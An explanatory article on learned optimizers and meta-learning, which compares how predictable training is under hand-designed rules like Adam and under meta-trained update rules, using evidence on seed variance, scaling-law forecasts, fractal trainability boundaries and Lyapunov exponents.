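# Does learning the learning rule make AI training harder to predict?

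## What it means to learn a learning rule, and what could be predicted

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The function that computes each change is called the update rule. For most networks, people wrote this rule by hand, choosing a formula, justifying it and tuning a few constants. In learned optimization, a branch of meta-learning ("learning to learn"), a computer finds the rule by trying candidates on many small training runs and adjusting them until those runs go better. The resulting rules sometimes train networks faster than hand-written ones. But training a network this way depends on the earlier process that trained the rule, and it is unclear how that affects people's ability to predict how a run will turn out.

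### From a formula to a small network

The simplest hand-designed rule is gradient descent. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The gradient $g_t = \nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule steps the other way:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t .$$

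The constant $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In practice each gradient comes from a small random batch of data, which makes it noisy.

Adam, the rule that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed, and still a standard choice for large models, adds a memory. For each weight it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 .$$

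Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to get $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The step is then

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

with a tiny $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero.

A good deal can be learned from this formula without running it. If every gradient is multiplied by a constant $c$, the top and bottom of the fraction are both multiplied by $c$, so the step stays the same. The fraction also rarely exceeds 1 in size, so a weight rarely moves by more than about $\alpha$ in one step. Kingma and Ba work out the exception, a weight whose gradient was zero at every step before the current one. It can move by up to $\alpha(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, or about $3.2\alpha$ at the default settings.

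A learned optimizer puts a small neural network where the fraction stands. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*, built a very small one. For each weight, its network takes in 39 numbers. They include the weight itself, its gradient, running averages of the gradient over three timescales, a running average of the squared gradient, and ratios of these much like Adam's own. Others summarise the squared gradients in the weight's row and column of its matrix, and eleven depend only on how many steps have passed. Two hidden layers of four units each turn these into a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$ (a different $m$ from Adam's), and the weight changes by

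$$\Delta\theta = \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m},$$

which the optimizer subtracts from the weight. Both $\lambda$s are fixed at 0.001 to keep the first steps small. The whole rule has 197 parameters of its own, its meta-parameters. The same 197 serve every weight, so the rule fits a network of any size.

Both ideas came from earlier work. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) applied one small network to every weight separately, using an LSTM, a type of network with a memory. The split into direction and step length comes from *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017), which modelled it on Adam and a related rule.

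Metz and colleagues rescale all the inputs except the step-count ones to a standard size, so multiplying every gradient by a constant still changes almost nothing, as with Adam. But Adam's bound on the step no longer holds, because nothing in the formula limits $d$ or $m$, and how far a weight moves depends on 197 numbers that no person chose. Designers can restore a limit. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) does so by rescaling the network's output to a standard size and letting the user set the learning rate.

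### The two loops

The meta-parameters, written $\phi$ from here on, come from a second layer of training. Call a task $\tau$ a network design with its starting weights, its data and its loss. The inner loop is an ordinary training run on that task, in which the rule $f_\phi$ updates the weights together with a memory $s_t$ that holds its running averages:

$$(\theta_t, s_t) = f_\phi(\theta_{t-1},\, g_t,\, s_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

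The outer loop, or meta-training, looks for the $\phi$ that makes such runs go well on average over a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_\tau\big(\theta_t(\phi)\big) \right].$$

The quantity in square brackets is the meta-loss, the sequence of $T$ steps is the unroll, and $T$ is the horizon. Most of the difficulty comes from $\theta_t(\phi)$, because the weights at step $t$ depend on $\phi$ through every earlier step, and over a long unroll that dependence can become chaotic.

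In each round of meta-training, the outer loop draws some tasks, runs the current rule on them, estimates the meta-gradient (the derivative of the meta-loss with respect to $\phi$) and adjusts $\phi$ slightly. Andrychowicz and colleagues computed the meta-gradient by differentiating back through the unroll, assuming for simplicity that the gradients fed to the rule do not depend on $\phi$. Metz and colleagues estimated it by perturbing $\phi$ at random and comparing scores. Their inner runs lasted 2,000 steps, and one experiment took two to four days. Both groups updated $\phi$ with Adam, which is a hand-designed rule.

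People choose the meta-loss, and their choices vary. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that scoring a rule only on the loss at the end of the run makes training the rule inefficient, so they added up the losses at all steps instead. *L-SR1* (2025) describes this kind of sum as common practice. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), the score is the held-out loss after each update divided by the held-out loss before the unroll began, which makes scores more comparable between tasks with large and small losses. The outer loop improves whatever the meta-loss measures, so a rule scored on its first 2,000 steps has not been directly trained to behave well at step 20,000.

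People who use Adam also run an outer loop when they tune it. Someone who tries seven learning rates and keeps the best has minimised a meta-loss over a $\phi$ with a single entry, and Metz and colleagues say there is no formal difference between this kind of tuning and meta-training. The practical difference is in the number of parameters and what they mean. Each of Adam's few constants has a role that can be described in a sentence, unlike the 197 parameters in the small learned optimizer or the 37,389 in the 2026 one. A fair comparison of predictability is between a learned optimizer and Adam plus the tuning it needs.

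### Three forms of learned rule

Neural learned optimizers like these are the most studied form. They assume that a loss is given and that its gradient is available.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, leaves more for the rule to settle, since no data set contains the right answers. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, meta-trained a rule that they named Learned Policy Gradient. The agent has a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and it also produces a vector of predictions $y_\theta(s)$ to which the designers assign no meaning. An LSTM takes in the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and the predictions, working backwards along the agent's recent history, and outputs two targets, $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$. With both targets held fixed,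 the agent's weights then move in the direction that most quickly raises the average, over its recent steps, of

$$\hat\pi \,\log \pi_\theta(a|s) \;-\; \alpha_y\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big).$$

The first term makes an action more likely when $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The second moves the predictions towards $\hat y$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the gap between the two. In a standard algorithm, people would define $y$ as expected future reward, but here meta-training determines what, if anything, it stands for. The outer loop has the same structure as before, except that it maximises the reward the agent collects at the end of its training.

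In the remaining form, a search procedure looks through formulas or short programs and returns one that a person can print, with no neural network inside it. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, did this for single-layer networks. The change to a weight was a weighted sum of four quantities available at that connection (the input, the output, the desired output and the current weight) and their six pairwise products. The ten coefficients and an overall scale fitted into a string of 35 bits. A genetic algorithm bred a population of 40 such strings for 1,000 generations, scoring each rule by how well networks performed after ten passes through their training examples. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) also breeds formulas, and starts later searches from rules that earlier searches found.

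All three forms began well before the current interest in them. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, though he conceded that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference. Chalmers's evolved formulas followed in 1990. At about the same time, Samy Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier, in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, treated the rule as a function with adjustable parameters that gradient descent or a genetic algorithm could fit. *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs* (Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, 1995) studied how rules fitted on one set of tasks perform on another. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, recounts the next steps, including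 Sepp Hochreiter's use of LSTMs in 2001 to learn fast learning algorithms for simple families of functions. In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues extended that work to small image classifiers, where their learned rule beat tuned versions of Adam and other standard optimizers on the kinds of task it had trained on.

### Four senses of "predictable"

Calling a training method unpredictable can mean any of four things, and a rule can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another.

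People who call training hard to predict often mean *spread*, where the same set-up gives different results from run to run. A researcher can test for it by keeping the rule, the task and all other settings fixed, changing only the seed (the number that fixes random choices such as starting weights and data order), and measuring how much the final loss varies. Ten runs give a rough estimate. The estimate means little without the same measurement for a tuned hand-designed rule on the same task.

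*Sensitivity* is how much a tiny change in the starting weights alters a training run. To measure it, the experimenter keeps the seed fixed, changes one starting weight by, say, a millionth, and tracks the distance $\delta_t$ between the original and altered runs. If this distance grows roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, with the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ above zero, while the weights stay within bounds, the training run is chaotic. Even then, the two runs can end with quite different weights and nearly the same loss, so a good test records both weights and loss.

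For anyone planning an expensive run, *extrapolation* probably matters most, meaning whether small or short runs predict large or long ones. The test is to fit a curve to the small runs, write down a forecast for the big one, and then check the error. In an early example, Andrychowicz and colleagues got mixed results. They meta-trained their rule on 100-step runs of a network with 20 hidden units, and it still beat the standard optimizers over 200 steps. It also worked with 40 units and with a second layer. But it failed when they changed the network's activation function (the simple curve that each unit applies to its input) from a sigmoid to the now common ReLU, and nothing in the earlier results had suggested that it would.

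A learned rule can perform well at scale and still be hard to predict. Oh and colleagues meta-trained their rule only on toy environments such as small grid worlds, and they describe its successful transfer to Atari video games as surprising. A rule that always did slightly worse than Adam, by the same margin, would be easier to plan around.

Lastly, there is *readability*, whether a person can foresee a rule's behaviour by studying it. One could test this by giving someone the rule, describing a situation (gradients that suddenly grow tenfold, or flip sign at every step), and checking whether they can work out the resulting update. For Adam, several such questions can be answered, as the bound on its step shows. *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) argues that learned optimizers often rely on opaque internal states, which make their behaviour hard to reason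 about. It offers no measurement to support this judgement, and Metz and colleagues point out that their smallest rules, written out in full, are only a handful of arithmetic operations per weight, which blurs the line with hand-designed ones. Short formulas can be obscure too. Chalmers thought even the gross qualitative properties of a given learning algorithm were very difficult to predict in advance. Reading also has limits for any rule. For example, Adam's formula bounds the next step, but a person can't tell from it where the weights will be after ten thousand steps.

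### Three things that might be unpredictable

Each of these questions can apply to the outer loop, a frozen rule (one whose meta-parameters stay fixed during use), or a rule that keeps changing as it runs. Much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

Chalmers's experiment shows how far the outer loop and its product can come apart. Ten searches that differed only in their seeds ended with rules scoring anywhere from 79.2% to 98.3%, where 50% is chance. Two of the ten arrived at the delta rule, a textbook method that people had worked out long before, and two more found close variants of it. Nobody could have said which search would succeed. Yet one of the winners reads

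$$\Delta w_{ij} = 4\,a_j\,(t_i - o_i),$$

where $a_j$ is the input, $t_i$ the desired output and $o_i$ the actual one. It behaves exactly as it would if a person had written it. Learned Policy Gradient points the same way on a larger scale: Oh and colleagues found that its meta-training could be "very hard and unstable" and added extra terms to steady it, but the finished rule still worked far from where it had trained.

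A learned rule can also fail on new tasks. When Chalmers gave the search one task, it found rules that scored about 90% on that task, much as it did with twenty, but those rules averaged 53% on tasks it had not met. Metz and colleagues saw something similar during meta-training. Their optimizer at first improved on two tasks together, then kept improving on the one it was training for while getting worse on the other. A falling meta-loss is therefore no evidence that the frozen rule will work well on new tasks.

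There is a mathematical reason for the gap. The outer loop has to try many values of $\phi$, including bad ones, and estimate how the result of a run changes with $\phi$. Someone using the finished rule keeps $\phi$ fixed, so erratic behaviour at values the search left behind can ruin meta-gradients without affecting that user. In use, a frozen rule is a fixed function from gradients to updates, just as Adam is, so any difference in predictability has to come from what the function does.

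Rules that keep changing lack that fixed point. In Adam or a learned optimizer, the running averages change during training, but the function that uses them does not. In a self-modifying system, the function changes too. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (Schmidhuber, 1993) described a network that could in principle run and improve its own weight-change algorithm. *Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) removed the separate outer loop and let a network modify itself, giving more computing time to the versions that performed better. It learned to solve simple control problems. A test of such a system describes only the rule in use at the time of the test. A small change in the weights can alter the rule, which then alters the later weights. This loop might amplify errors or damp them, and testing frozen rules cannot show which.

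## How predictable training is with hand-designed rules

When a large language model is trained with a hand-designed rule such as gradient descent or Adam, developers can often predict the loss it will reach, in good cases to within a fraction of a per cent, as long as they avoid settings at which training breaks down. But nobody can predict the final value of a particular weight, and a tiny change at the start of a run can alter nearly all the weights.

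### What one changed weight does

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to some step, made two copies, added a little noise to the weights of one, and trained both to the end. They used the same data in the same order for both copies and fixed every other random choice, so any difference between the copies had to come from the added noise. The main experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

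Distance between the final weights is a poor guide to whether two networks have learned different things, so the experimenters also measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The loss barrier is the most by which it rises above a straight-line blend of the losses at the ends:

$$\max_{0<a<1}\Big[L\big(a\theta+(1-a)\theta'\big)-a\,L(\theta)-(1-a)\,L(\theta')\Big].$$

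The copies lie in the same valley of the loss if the barrier is near zero, and a ridge separates them if it is high.

At the start of training, noise of about 0.01% of the weights' initial scale reliably produced high barriers, and changing a single weight was enough to produce one. After 0.5% of training, the same changes had much less effect, and by the halfway point only very large ones, a tenth of the initial scale, produced any barrier.

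Runs were less sensitive with larger batches and with a longer warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate climbs from a low value (20% of training instead of 2%). A wider, shallower network with a similar number of parameters was also less sensitive, although that comparison can't separate width from depth. Even the long warm-up and the wide network together did not remove the barriers caused by nudges at the start. Adam, the usual baseline for learned optimizers, made runs more sensitive than plain stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches).

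Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training, so this is not chaos in the strict sense, despite the paper's title. The curves for large and small nudges nearly coincided, whereas under a law like $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ a nudge ten times larger would keep the copies ten times further apart.

Exponential separation does occur at unusually high learning rates. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units to recognise handwritten digits, computing each gradient on the whole data set. At a learning rate of 10, networks whose weights differed by no more than $10^{-8}$ moved apart exponentially for about 30 steps before the distance levelled off. The average Lyapunov exponent was about 0.68, so the gap nearly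 doubled at every step. This growth did not appear at low learning rates. This experiment and the ResNet one differ in network, data and schedule, so they don't contradict each other. The ResNet copies may also have gone through a burst of exponential growth too brief to show up over a whole run. That would explain why the size of the nudge hardly mattered, but nobody has shown it.

### Why different weights can give nearly the same loss

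Kwok and colleagues trained their networks long enough to reach similar performance, whatever happened to the weights. A problem with two weights shows how this can be. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, analysed losses of the form

$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12(uv-y)^2 .$$

When $y=1$, the loss is zero at $(1,1)$, at $(4,\tfrac14)$, at $(-2,-\tfrac12)$ and everywhere else on the curve $uv=1$. The starting point and the learning rate determine where on the curve a run stops, which doesn't affect the final loss. Large networks have many directions in which the weights can change without changing the loss. For instance, doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

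Liang and Montúfar proved that almost every starting point has an exact critical learning rate, below which gradient descent reaches zero loss and above which it does not. Their formula gives about 0.83 for a start near $u=2$, $v=0$. Close to the critical value, the loss can still be predictable, but arbitrarily small changes in the start can send the run to a balanced solution or to one with enormously unequal weights. Measuring the start more precisely doesn't help predict which. At smaller learning rates the behaviour is stable.

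In real networks, redundancy is only part of the explanation. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, so Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would align their copies. None they found lowered the barriers. A better search might succeed, but the result suggests that the copies had learned different functions. They could still have similar losses because the loss is an average over many examples, and networks that fail on different examples can have the same average.

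Language models show the same pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied fifty training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between seeds of the same size, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds gave to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The predictions first converged, then diverged sharply. Late in training, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but the smaller models' predictions never did.

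### How much the loss varies between seeds

Loss itself varies little between random seeds. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 over five seeds for a model with 50 million parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on a much smaller data set. Losses for such models are typically around 3 or 4, so both standard deviations are well under 1% of the loss.

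The second of these experiments also separated the sources of randomness. Varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.0076, and varying only the order of the data gave 0.0072. If the two effects added up as independent noise, varying both would give about 0.0105, but the observed value was 0.0082. Each estimate is rough because it comes from five runs. Still, the pattern fits the copy-and-perturb results, in which almost any disturbance at the start was enough to change the course of a run, and a second disturbance added little.

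A standard deviation can miss rare failures. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs had sudden spikes in the loss and ended with accuracies far from those of the other eight. No run at the smaller sizes stood out like this. If a fifth of runs failed this way, a sample of five runs would include no failures about a third of the time. van der Wal and colleagues could recognise the two bad runs from summary statistics of their weights, even with a statistical model fitted to smaller networks. But they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to do so reliably, too late to save much computing time.

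Predictability also depends on what is measured. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight different seeds varied greatly in accuracy on several benchmarks, even when only the starting weights changed. Their perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was relatively stable.

In reinforcement learning, a good score is a poor guide to how easily a run might have failed. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested three standard hand-designed algorithms that were earning comparable rewards while learning to control a simulated running robot. After a single brief increase in the learning rate, PPO collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 carried on learning. How fragile a learned reinforcement learning rule looks could therefore depend on which of these algorithms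 it is compared with.

### Forecasting large runs from small ones

Because the loss varies so little between seeds, small runs can say something about large ones. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of many small runs. A common form is

$$L(t,p)=L_0+A\,t^{-\mu}+B\,p^{-\nu},$$

where $t$ is the number of training tokens, $p$ the number of parameters and $L_0$ a floor that no amount of either would get below. The other constants come from the fit.

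One of the cleanest tests is a forecast that the developers of a family of research models registered in advance. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a scaling law predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the run's computing power.

The shape of the whole loss curve can be predictable too. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, show why this follows from the scaling law. Computing cost is proportional to $t\,p$. Choosing units so that $A=B=1$, and minimising the loss at a fixed cost, gives the condition $\mu t^{-\mu}=\nu p^{-\nu}$. Suppose every model trains for the number of tokens that satisfies it. Subtract $L_0$ from the loss after a fraction $x$ of training, divide by the same quantity at the end, and the result is

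$$\ell(x)=\frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1},\qquad r=\nu/\mu .$$

The model size $p$ has cancelled, so after this rescaling models of every size should follow the same curve. In experiments with transformers (the standard design for language models) of about 10 to 80 million parameters, the curves did coincide. When the learning rate fell to zero over the run, the differences between sizes were smaller than the differences between random seeds at a single size, in some cases for the whole second half of training. Dividing each curve by its own final value cancels much of the noise, so this result is weaker than it sounds. The method gives only the shape of the curve, so the final loss still has to come from the scaling law.

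Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same regularity in language models from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They used departures from the common curve to detect training problems, and in a 1.8-billion-parameter run this revealed a numerical fault well before the raw loss began to rise.

This regularity depends on the settings as well as the rule. Bergsma and colleagues had to match the number of tokens per parameter, the learning-rate schedule and the span of past updates over which AdamW (Adam with a steady shrinking of the weights) in effect averages. When Qiu and colleagues used one learning rate for every width instead of adjusting it, the curves no longer coincided, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical. Researchers have spent years working out how to adjust the settings of hand-designed rules with scale. A learned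 optimizer might extrapolate badly simply because it lacks a comparable recipe.

Even with such recipes, forecasts often go wrong. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws and found enough variation between random seeds that training several small models was sometimes more useful than training one large one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how major scaling studies disagreed with each other, and cites a survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. Forecasts of task performance also work only over a limited range of compute. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), predictions of a 12-billion-parameter model's pass rate on a benchmark were useful only when based on models within about a factor of 100 of its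 compute.

### The ragged edge of trainability

All these forecasts assume that training works, but the loss diverges if the learning rate is too high. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, tested whether a clean threshold separates learning rates that work from those that fail. The test network had 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 weights, and the main experiments used 272 random training examples. Each of the network's two layers had its own learning rate. Sohl-Dickstein trained the network for 500 steps at every point of a fine grid of learning-rate pairs, always from the same starting weights, and coloured each point by whether training had converged. A series of about 50 images then zoomed in on part of the boundary, each at twice the magnification of the one before.

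The boundary kept showing new detail at finer scales, over more than ten orders of magnitude, down to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. This held in all six versions of the experiment, which included different activation functions, random batches and a data set with a single example.

Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, counts a training run as convergent if the average of its last 20 loss values is below 1, with the loss scaled to start at 1. Torkamandi reports boundaries with fractal dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. To find the dimension $D$, one covers the image with boxes of side $\epsilon$ and counts those that contain some of the boundary. The count grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-D}$. A smooth curve has $D=1$, and a boundary so dense that it fills the plane has $D=2$.

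The dimension has a direct meaning for prediction. The boxes that touch the boundary cover a total area proportional to

$$\epsilon^{-D}\times\epsilon^2=\epsilon^{\,2-D},$$

and in that area, knowing the learning rates to a precision of $\epsilon$ isn't enough to tell success from failure. For a smooth boundary, ten times more precision shrinks the doubtful area to a tenth. At $D=1.17$ it shrinks to about a seventh. At $D=1.98$ it shrinks by less than 5%, so extra precision is almost worthless.

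These numbers describe regions that Sohl-Dickstein picked by hand, and not every part of the boundary is like this. When the input layer's learning rate is very small, for example, only the output layer learns, so the problem becomes linear regression, whose behaviour is known exactly and isn't fractal.

Torkamandi extended the experiment to a transformer with 95,973 parameters, trained on Shakespeare's works with Adam. One learning rate applied to the attention layers (the parts that relate characters in the text to each other) and another to everything else. The regions Torkamandi examined had dimensions from about 1.54 to 1.98. This experiment used a stricter test for convergence, which required, among other conditions, that recent losses average below 0.4 on a scale set by the first loss. A run could therefore fail by learning too slowly, without diverging, and some of the raggedness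 may come from runs that finished just above or below the cut-off.

A fractal boundary doesn't require a neural network at all. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent on a single number $x$ with the loss

$$f(x)=x^2+a\cos(2\pi x/w),$$

a smooth bowl with ripples of height $a$ and wavelength $w$. Its second derivative is $2-(4\pi^2a/w^2)\cos(2\pi x/w)$, which becomes negative somewhere once $a/w^2$ exceeds $1/(2\pi^2)$, or about 0.05. From that point on the loss is non-convex, meaning that it curves downwards in places. Liu calls $a/w^2$ the roughness, and found that the boundary between working and failing learning rates changed from simple to fractal at about the same value. With $a=0.2$ and $w=0.1$ the roughness is 20, and the dimension was 0.996, where the maximum is 1 because the learning rates lie on a line.

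A small change in the learning rate puts $x$ in a slightly different place. The ripples can make the gradient there very different, and the next step then increases the difference in $x$.

Non-convexity doesn't always have this effect. The two-weight loss $\tfrac12(uv-y)^2$ is also non-convex, but Liang and Montúfar proved that the starting points from which it trains form a region with a smooth edge, apart from points too rare to hit at random. The edge became fractal when they added a penalty on large weights, which real training often includes.

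### Why good settings lie near the edge

The boundary's shape matters because the fastest settings tend to be close to it, as a textbook example shows. Suppose the loss is a bowl that is steep in one direction, with curvature 100, and shallow in another, with curvature 1. At each step, gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature $h$ by $1-\alpha h$. The steep direction diverges once $\alpha$ exceeds $2/100=0.02$. In the shallow direction, the error is multiplied by $1-\alpha$, so it shrinks faster as $\alpha$ increases towards that limit. The best compromise is $\alpha=2/(100+1)\approx0.0198$, about 1% below the rate at which training diverges.

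Real networks are less simple because their curvature changes during training. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes gradient descent at practical learning rates as being at the boundary of stability, where the largest curvature is about $2/\alpha$. In Farid's experiments, a small transformer trained without diverging while several curvatures were 5% to 14% above that value, so the formula for a fixed bowl doesn't locate the true boundary. In the digit-recognition experiments of Jiménez-González and colleagues, training was fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, which was also where training had become sensitive to the starting weights for virtually all starts.

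This matters for learned rules because an outer loop searches for fast settings. Sohl-Dickstein's images already map a meta-loss, with the two learning rates as the meta-parameters $\phi$ and the shade of each successful run showing its total loss over training. Minimizing the meta-loss leads towards the best settings and therefore, Sohl-Dickstein argues, towards the edge. A tiny change in $\phi$ there can turn a good run into a failed one, so the meta-gradient is a poor guide.

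A person who tunes Adam ends up in the same region but can then choose a slightly lower learning rate. In the bowl example, a learning rate 10% below the limit takes only about 10% more steps. An outer loop keeps such a margin only if doing so improves the meta-loss. Averaging over many tasks and seeds helps, since a rule that fails on some of them scores badly, but this keeps the rule safely below the limit only on tasks like those in meta-training. The limit may be different on a new task.

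## Why small changes to a learned rule can change its results greatly

A training run applies its update rule thousands of times, each time starting from the weights the previous step left. A change to the rule that shifts the weights slightly at step 1 therefore changes the starting point of every later step. The chain rule of calculus gives an exact expression for whether that shift grows or dies out. The same expression determines the meta-gradient, which the outer loop needs, and how sensitive a run is to its starting weights. A meta-gradient that blows up therefore suggests, but does not prove, that training is unpredictable.

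### Following a change through a run

Write $z_t$ for everything that passes from one step to the next, meaning the weights $\theta_t$ and the rule's memory $s_t$. One step of training is then $z_t = F_t(z_{t-1}, \phi)$, where $F_t$ covers both computing the gradient on that step's data and applying the rule. The meta-parameters $\phi$ affect $z_t$ directly, through step $t$ itself, and indirectly, because they already affected $z_{t-1}$:

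$$\frac{dz_t}{d\phi} = J_t\,\frac{dz_{t-1}}{d\phi} + B_t, \qquad J_t=\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial z_{t-1}}, \quad B_t=\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial \phi}.$$

The matrix $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the step. Its entries give the change in each number of the new state per unit change in each number of the old one. The starting state doesn't depend on $\phi$, so after three steps the total effect is $B_3 + J_3B_2 + J_3J_2B_1$. Continuing in this way and averaging the loss over the unroll gives the meta-gradient:

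$$\frac{dM}{d\phi} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla L_t^{\top} \sum_{k=1}^{t} \big(J_t J_{t-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\big)\, B_k ,$$

where $M$ is the meta-loss and $\nabla L_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_t$. Each term takes the direct effect of $\phi$ at step $k$, carries it forward through all the steps up to $t$, and converts it into a change in loss. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, point out that the same formula applies to any process that repeats a step many times, including physics simulations.

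The trouble comes from multiplying many Jacobians together. In a run of 2,000 steps, the first step's effect on the last passes through 1,999 of them. That effect grows by a factor of more than 400 million if each Jacobian enlarges it by 1%, and shrinks to about two billionths of its original size if each reduces it by 1%.

For plain gradient descent, the Jacobian is $I-\alpha H$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In a direction with curvature $h$, this is the factor $1-\alpha h$ from the bowl example, which exceeds 1 in size when $\alpha h$ is above 2 or $h$ is negative. Where the loss curves downwards, as on a ridge between two valleys, nearby runs therefore move apart at any learning rate.

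For a learned optimizer that subtracts an update $U_\phi(\theta, g, s)$ from the weights, the part of the Jacobian that links old weights to new ones is

$$\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial \theta_{t-1}} = I - \frac{\partial U}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial U}{\partial g}\,H .$$

In a learned optimizer, the slope of the update with respect to the gradient takes the place of $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ in gradient descent makes the slope smaller everywhere, but a learned optimizer's slope depends on all the meta-parameters and can be gentle for most inputs and very steep for a few. Andrychowicz and colleagues treated the gradients as independent of $\phi$, which in effect dropped the last term, including the curvature.

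### The link to Lyapunov exponents

Now leave the rule alone and change the starting state by a tiny amount $\delta_0$. After $t$ steps the difference is approximately $J_tJ_{t-1}\cdots J_1\,\delta_0$, which involves the same product. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, uses this connection to study recurrent neural networks, which apply one function again and again to their own state. The Lyapunov exponents are

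$$\lambda_i = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t \ln \sigma_i\big(J_t J_{t-1}\cdots J_1\big),$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which the product stretches or shrinks changes along its main directions. A positive exponent means that part of the gradient explodes. If all the exponents are negative, the effects of early steps fade and the meta-gradient reflects only the most recent ones. The gradient carries information across a long run only if some exponents are close to zero.

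Chaos requires both a positive exponent and motion that stays within bounds, so *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) calls a positive exponent necessary but not sufficient. The definition also assumes infinite time, but real training runs end, and Farid adds that the data and the learning-rate schedule keep changing the map during training. A run can therefore amplify changes for its first few hundred steps and shrink them afterwards, which a single exponent would not show.

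### An example with one weight

Consider a single weight $x$ with the loss

$$L(x)=\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac12x^2 ,$$

which has two valleys, at $x=1$ and $x=-1$, and a hump between them at 0. Gradient descent on this loss is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\alpha(x_t^3-x_t)=(1+\alpha)x_t-\alpha x_t^3 .$$

The Jacobian is the single number $1+\alpha-3\alpha x^2$, which equals $1-2\alpha$ at either minimum. With a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.25$ it is 0.5, so each step near a minimum halves the error. An initial error of 0.1 falls below $10^{-10}$ in 30 steps.

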